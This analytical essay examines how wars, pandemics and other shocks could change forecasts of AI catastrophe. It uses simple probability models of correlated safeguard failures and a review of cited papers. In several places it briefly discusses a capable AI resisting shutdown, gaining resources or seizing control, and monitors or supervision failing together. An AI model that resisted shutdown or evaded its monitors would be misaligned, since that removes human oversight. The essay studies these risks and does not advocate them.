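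One reader replied that the procedure stops making sense if AGI and war have common causes, such as the speed of technological progress. Another objected to treating AGI and war as independent at all, since armies paid for much early computing and a war could make governments develop AI faster. Both objections are good, and they matter here because in Alice's world a war can prevent AGI but cannot make it any more or less safe.

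The distortion is large in the example because Alice is certain that one of the two events will happen. If nuclear war had a 10% chance of happening over the century, spread evenly, the conditional median would be about 48.7 years instead of 50. This bias is therefore probably small compared with the other uncertainties in the survey of AI researchers.

Vague wording may be a bigger problem. A reader of Garrabrant's post gives the example of forecasting the first human landing on another planet. The worse a possible disaster is, the more it delays the landing and the later the forecast date. Once it counts as a catastrophe, the condition excludes it and the date jumps earlier. The phrase "major negative disruption" has the same problem. A researcher who thought a war over Taiwan would delay HLMI by five years might include the delay, while another might call the war a major disruption and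 leave it out.

### RAND's case for conditional questions

The RAND review discusses how much to trust forecasts of AGI. Sarma and colleagues used language models to draft most of its text, then checked and revised it. They describe it as a broad synthesis, not a systematic review.

Their main objection to the forecasts is the lack of a track record. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, which found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed. Skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to such questions. In an experiment from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests. Small teams built the most influential compute-based models, and no one has systematically replicated them.

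Wording can affect risk estimates even more than it did in the survey of AI researchers. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed college-educated members of the public, it showed one group examples of very unlikely events, with their odds, before asking for the risk of extinction from AI. That group's estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people asked differently. Experts are probably less easily swayed, but nobody has shown by how much.

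Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis largely assumes current trends in investment and progress will continue. They list things that could end those trends, including tighter credit, a shortage of compute and a public backlash, but do not explore that scenario in detail. In their summary, they mention a crisis over Taiwan as an example of an unlikely event that governments still plan for, but do not discuss how it would affect AI.

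They recommend that forecasters ask conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. A probability alone gives officials little help, because they can't use it to judge whether a decision would change the outcome. The same reasoning applies to shocks. An official deciding whether to keep AI safety staff at work during a war needs to know how much the war raises the risk, which can't be learned from a single figure for the century.

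### Forecasts of AI risk in the event of a war

None of the headline figures above is a probability of AI catastrophe given a war, a pandemic or a severe storm. The closest estimate is in *The Precipice*, where Ord guesses that existential risk would fall by about a tenth, from one in six to 15%, if the great powers were certain not to fight each other in the next hundred years. The guess covers every existential risk, so readers cannot tell how much of the reduction would come from lower AI risk. It is also one person's judgement from 2020, before the current generation of AI existed.

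A forecasting tournament could ask for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 with and without a war between the United States and China before 2035. The difference between the two answers would reflect more than the effect of the war, because war is more likely if the two countries are already racing to build AI, and that race would be dangerous even without fighting. Asking about a war that begins with an accident at sea would come closer to measuring the effect of the war itself.

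The table lists the main estimates and their conditions. "Left to the respondent" means that respondents could include or ignore the effects of other catastrophes, and readers cannot tell from the published figure which each person did.

| Estimate | Date | Condition stated | Interaction with other catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Future progress in artificial intelligence*: 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 | 2012–2013 | No major negative disruption to science | Excluded |
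| Grace and colleagues: 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 | 2023 | No major negative disruption to science | Excluded |
| Grace and colleagues: 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116 | 2023 | None | Left to the respondent |
| Grace and colleagues: 5% or 10% chance that AI causes extinction or similar | 2023 | None | Left to the respondent |
| Grace and colleagues: 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI | 2023 | HLMI will exist at some point | Excluded where a catastrophe prevents HLMI, otherwise left to the respondent |
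| Forecasting Research Institute tournament: 0.38% (superforecasters) or 3% (AI experts) chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 2022 | None in the announcement | Left to the respondent |
| Metaculus: about 3 points of a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 | 2026 | None reported | Left to the respondent |
| Ord: about 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century | 2020 | Allows for greater efforts to reduce risk | Included by judgement, with no separate figure for AI |
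| Carlsmith: about 5% by 2070, later more than 10% | 2021–2022 | Each step assumes the earlier ones | Left to Carlsmith's judgement |
| *Biological Anchors*: median of about 2050, around 2030 with newer data | 2020, since updated | Trends in compute continue | Excluded unless the user changes the inputs |

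## How much interaction could change the estimates

Nobody has measured how much a war or a pandemic would change the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the calculations in this section use invented numbers. The calculations can still show how strong an effect would have to be to matter, and which estimates it would change most. Researchers also disagree about whether outside shocks matter much, because they have different views of how an AI catastrophe would happen.

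### Many moderate harms, then a shock

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* proposes the accumulative hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, AI causes many harms that are serious but far from existential, such as fraud, disinformation, mass surveillance and unemployment, and each leaves institutions a little weaker. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived sets off failures that spread from one weakened system to the next, and civilisation never recovers. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

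In one scenario set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and people can no longer tell real news from fake. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out three continents. Unstable markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

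*A polycrisis threat model for AI*, by the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025), makes a related case from different evidence. Bales argues that AI's harms could worsen each other until they add up to a catastrophe, but he claims only that this is plausible enough to take seriously.

AI may also make the shock itself more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, borrow the term "risk factor" from Toby Ord. A risk factor raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, or weakens the response to one, even if it would not be such a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. Governments that think they are in an AI arms race may cooperate less, skip safety precautions and invest in autonomous weapons, all of which could make a war more likely or more dangerous. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately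 say little about how AI might reduce existential risk, so their paper does not show whether AI makes the world more dangerous on balance.

The first part of the accumulative hypothesis, that AI will do a lot of moderate harm, has some support. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no extra precautions. But they counted $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe, and the world economy can lose that much without coming near collapse.

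### A catastrophe that needs no shock

The opposing view is that the greatest danger comes from a highly capable AI system whose goals conflict with human interests. The usual argument is that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help it achieve almost any goal. A system that planned better than people and had access to money, factories and networks could therefore be dangerous even if no other catastrophe were happening. It might not face the kind of limit that predators face when prey runs short, because each resource it gained would help it gain the next.

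A healthy society would be little protection against an AI system that could defeat every safeguard. A war might make the catastrophe happen sooner or make it easier to cause, but the system could cause it without a war. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord considers an AI system seizing control the most plausible existential risk from AI. He adds that experts disagree, and that some worry more about misuse or a slow transfer of power to AI.

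Supporters of this view can also point out that ordinary disasters rarely do permanent damage on a global scale. People live in many places and circumstances, so an argument for human extinction has to explain why rescue, adaptation and recovery would all fail, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress. A hostile superintelligence would explain this because, unlike a blackout or a market crash, it could keep preventing recovery.

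### Where the two views part

Both sides can agree that AI will do moderate harm and that a war would make things worse. They disagree about whether societies repair such harm faster than it builds up, and about whether strong institutions could stop the most capable AI.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but most economies were growing again within a year or two, so it is weak evidence that such harm becomes permanent. Companies also repaired a good deal of the damage from the shocks of 2026. Chipmakers found other sources of helium, and Yandex restored the key functions of its services within three weeks. However, none of these shocks hit a society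 that AI had already weakened as badly as in the 2040 scenario.

The scenario is also a weak test of the hypothesis, because a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even in a healthy society. A better illustration would be an ordinary shock, such as a recession or a storm, that did little damage in a healthy society but ended civilisation in a less healthy one.

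Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in Kasirzadeh's account only makes things worse, whereas in reality people would protest, pass laws and refuse to use systems that harmed them. This is a fair criticism of the 2040 scenario, in which nobody resists with much success, but it is less fair to the hypothesis itself, since Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and says it is uncertain how different kinds of feedback would interact. Jedlička does not think resistance would necessarily keep people safe, because the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a major social conflict. Resistance might therefore stop a slow decline or trigger a collapse.

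The accumulative hypothesis is hard to test. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual harms deserve sustained attention even though no single event makes them obvious. That is reasonable, but if the harms are not obvious, a society that seems healthy might be close to collapse or nowhere near it. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to look for warning signs and simulate how the harms combine, but this work has yet to be done.

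The speed of AI progress matters to both sides. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps 143 lines of argument about existential risk from AI, lists as a disputed question how quickly decisive capability can emerge. If AI improves gradually, harm has time to build up and people have time to respond. If it improves suddenly, the state of society beforehand matters less.

However, a gradual catastrophe may not need a shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them, which could happen even in a century without a great war. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much a shock would add to the risk than about whether the change would be sudden or gradual.

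### A simple model of shocks

Let *a* be the chance of an AI catastrophe if the world stays calm, and *s* the chance of a major shock, such as a great-power war. If the shock happens, it multiplies the AI risk by *k*. The total risk is then

*a*(1 − *s*) + *kas* = *a*(1 + *s*(*k* − 1)).

Suppose that the calm risk is 5% and a shock has a 20% chance of happening.

| Effect of the shock on AI risk (*k*) | Total risk as a multiple of *a* | Total risk if *a* is 5% |
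|---|---|---|
| Halves it (0.5) | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| Doubles it (2) | 1.2 | 6% |
| Multiplies it by five (5) | 1.8 | 9% |
| Multiplies it by six (6) | 2 | 10% |

A shock that would double AI risk raises the total risk by only a fifth, because there is an 80% chance that the shock never happens. To double the total, the shock would have to make an AI catastrophe six times as likely. In the survey of AI researchers, estimates differed by about a factor of two depending on how a question was worded.

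Shocks can raise the total much more than they can lower it. If a war were certain to prevent an AI catastrophe, *k* would be zero, but the total would still be 80% of the calm risk because the war would happen only a fifth of the time.

No probability can exceed 100%, so *k* cannot be larger than 1/*a*. If the calm risk is 50%, a shock can at most double it, and the total can rise only to 60%. If the calm risk is 0.1%, *k* could in principle be as high as 1,000, and the total could rise to about 20%, or about 200 times the original estimate. A low estimate can therefore be wrong by a much larger factor than a high one. These are upper limits, and they don't justify raising every low estimate. That would require a reason to think that a war would make an AI catastrophe hundreds of times more likely.

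A forecaster who has already averaged over calm and troubled futures should not adjust the estimate for shocks again. In the example with *k* = 2, the average is 6%, and multiplying it by 1.2 a second time would wrongly give 7.2%. But a forecaster can include shocks and still misjudge them. If the true *k* is 5 and the forecaster assumed 2, the estimate should have been 9% instead of 6%.

AI could also raise *s*, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen fear. If an arms race raised the chance of war from 20% to 30%, and *k* were 5, the total risk of an AI catastrophe would rise from 9% to 11%. These figures exclude deaths from the extra wars themselves.

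Even when *k* is large, the shock may not cause the extra risk, since the rivalry behind a war may also make AI development careless. Ord makes a similar distinction between actions that lower a risk and discoveries that it was lower all along. The formula would still give the right total, because it depends only on how often a war and an AI catastrophe occur together. But preventing the war would leave the rivalry in place, and the AI risk might stay well above 5%.

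### How safeguards fail together

A shock could produce a value of *k* in the hundreds even by moderately weakening several safeguards at once. Suppose a developer tests its AI system before release, runs an automatic monitor and has staff ready to shut the system down. A catastrophe happens only if all three fail. In calm conditions each fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, so all three fail together 0.1% of the time.

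Now add a 5% chance of a shock in which each safeguard fails half the time. During the shock, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The overall chance is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 12.5% = about 0.72%.

Each safeguard is five times as likely to fail during the shock, so the chance of losing all three is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as high. Even though the shock is rare, it raises the overall chance to about seven times the chance in calm conditions.

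The developer might notice that, once shocks are included, each safeguard fails 12% of the time on average, and use that figure instead of 10%. If it still treated the failures as independent, it would get 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.17%. The correct answer is four times higher because the failures tend to happen at the same time.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns Carlsmith's chain of steps into an interactive model, gives a rule for multiplying two uncertain quantities. The average of their product is the product of their averages plus their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. For two of the safeguards above, the product of the averages is 1.44% and the covariance adds 0.76 percentage points, for a total of 2.2%. The post applies the rule to experts' uncertain estimates. Their covariances are probably not zero, but the model leaves them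 out.

A developer worried about shocks could reduce the risk from 0.72% to 0.32% by adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness. Protecting one of the existing three instead, so that it still failed only 10% of the time during a shock, would reduce the risk to 0.22%.

Real safety methods seem to share weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven methods for keeping an AI system's goals compatible with human ones against seven conditions in which they might fail. Three methods that need few extra resources to use with today's models, including training on human ratings, shared almost all the same weaknesses. Six of the seven methods would be at risk of failing if a system behaved well in training but generalised in a dangerous way. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their judgement rather than experiments.

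Their analysis suggests how a war could do particular harm. The methods with the fewest shared weaknesses, such as building an AI that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own, are expensive or limit what the system can do. A company in a wartime race would probably be less willing to accept those drawbacks. It might then rely entirely on the cheaper methods, which are likely to fail together.

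Correlated failures matter much less if any single failure can cause a catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares takes roughly this view and lists several things that all have to go right for humanity to survive. With the same figures as before, the chance that at least one of three safeguards fails is 27.1% in calm conditions and 30.1% once the shock is included. If the failures were independent at the 12% average, it would be 31.9%. Correlation slightly lowers the risk here because, when failures tend to happen together, there are more futures with no failures. Shocks therefore give people who think AI is dangerous by default less reason to change their estimates.

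### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start by asking how humanity might survive AI. They describe four ways:

- Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that would destroy humanity.

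They treat these as four layers of safety, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To estimate the chance of this, they multiply the probability that the first layer fails by the probability that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each probability is 50%, the chance of destruction is 6.25%.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier layers having failed, so the layers need not be independent. But the person choosing the numbers may overlook shocks that weaken several layers. For example, a war between the United States and China would make a worldwide ban harder to agree on, rush work on AI goals and disrupt supervision, though it could hardly change what is scientifically possible.

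The table adjusts three sets of estimates from *AI Survival Stories* for a 20% chance of a shock that triples the odds of failure for every layer except the scientific barriers. If the shock occurs, a 10% chance of failure rises to 25%, a 50% chance to 75%, and a 90% chance to about 96%. The table's figures are more naturally read as estimates for a single century, because *AI Survival Stories* considers several thousand years, over which some great shock is very likely.

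| Chance that each layer fails in calm conditions | Risk in calm conditions | Risk if the shock happens | Average risk | Average divided by calm risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (strong optimist) | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.04% | 3.9 |
| 50% (moderate optimist) | 6.25% | 21.1% | 9.2% | 1.5 |
| 90% (pessimist) | 65.6% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 1.05 |

The strong optimist's estimate is wrong by the largest factor but changes by only 0.03 percentage points. The other two estimates each rise by about three percentage points, which would matter far more in deciding how much to spend on prevention.

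In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that the layers depend on each other even without a shock. The best way to supervise very powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI has safe goals. If so, some methods of supervision fail whenever the third layer fails. Grossi therefore lowers the chance that supervision succeeds from 50% to 25%, which raises the risk from 6.25% to 9.375%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) If some methods also depend on a successful ban, the risk rises to 10.4%.

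Grossi's figures apply only to someone who chose 50% for lack of better information. Cappelen and colleagues ask how likely supervision is to succeed after AI has turned out to have dangerous goals, so a careful forecaster may already have allowed for the problem. But Grossi is right that people can easily underestimate how much one failure should change their estimate of the next.

A shock could also strengthen one layer and weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues think an AI accident might persuade governments to ban further research, just as nuclear accidents made it harder to build reactors. Grossi replies that a ban might eventually fail after years of little safety research, leaving people to face powerful AI with outdated ways to control it. As with a chip shortage, the benefit depends on how people use the delay.

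In their responses to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, because humanity might survive in some way they have not listed. Adding one more way to survive, with a 50% chance of success, would halve the 6.25% to about 3.1%, and adding four such ways would cut it to about 0.4%. But the result is an upper bound only if the estimated chances of failure are high enough. A forecaster who assumed calm conditions for all four layers could set these too low and underestimate the risk, even if the list left out many ways to survive.

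In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh suggested that risks which build up slowly might need a different model. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model can include these risks because it covers such a long period. Fairly weak AI systems that caused human extinction over several centuries would count as extremely powerful in their model. The model can therefore accommodate both Kasirzadeh's hypothesis and the opposing view, but it can't show which is more likely.

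### When another catastrophe comes first

All these calculations assume that people can still build AI after the shock. A war that destroyed humanity or permanently ended advanced technology would also end the risk from AI. An estimate of AI risk can therefore fall because such a war has become more likely.

Suppose AI would have a 20% chance of destroying humanity if nothing else did, and some other catastrophe has an independent 10% chance of destroying humanity first. The AI risk then falls to 90% of 20%, or 18%, but the total risk rises to 28%.

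Cappelen and colleagues suggest accounting for other catastrophes by subtracting their probability from the overall chance that humanity is destroyed. This works if the overall figure covers every cause, in which case subtracting 10% from 28% leaves 18%. Subtracting the 10% from the original 20% would leave only 10%, which assumes that every other catastrophe happens in a future where AI would have destroyed humanity anyway.

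The order of events also affects each catastrophe's share of the total. If the other catastrophe were just as likely to come after the AI disaster as before it, the total would still be 28%, but AI would account for 19 percentage points and the other catastrophe for 9. The 2% of futures in which both were on course to happen would be split equally between them.

A survivable war could hide this effect by also raising the AI risk. Suppose again that the AI risk in calm conditions is 20%.

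| What happens first | Chance | AI risk if it happens | Contribution to AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the world stays calm | 70% | 20% | 14 points |
| A war that humanity survives | 20% | 30% | 6 points |
| A different existential catastrophe | 10% | 0% | 0 points |

The AI risk is still exactly 20%, the same as if other catastrophes had no effect on it. But the total risk is 30%, and 6 of the 20 percentage points of AI risk come from futures in which a war happens first.

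If governments could rule out the other existential catastrophe, and the futures in which it would have happened stayed calm instead, the AI risk would rise from 20% to 22%, but the total risk would fall from 30% to 22%. The world would be much safer, though someone who looked only at the AI figure would think it had become more dangerous.

Cappelen and colleagues also leave out cases in which a race to build AI leads the United States and China into nuclear war before either has built extremely powerful AI. That is reasonable in a model of whether humanity survives powerful AI, but adding the model's result to a separate estimate of nuclear risk would omit these wars unless the second estimate includes them.
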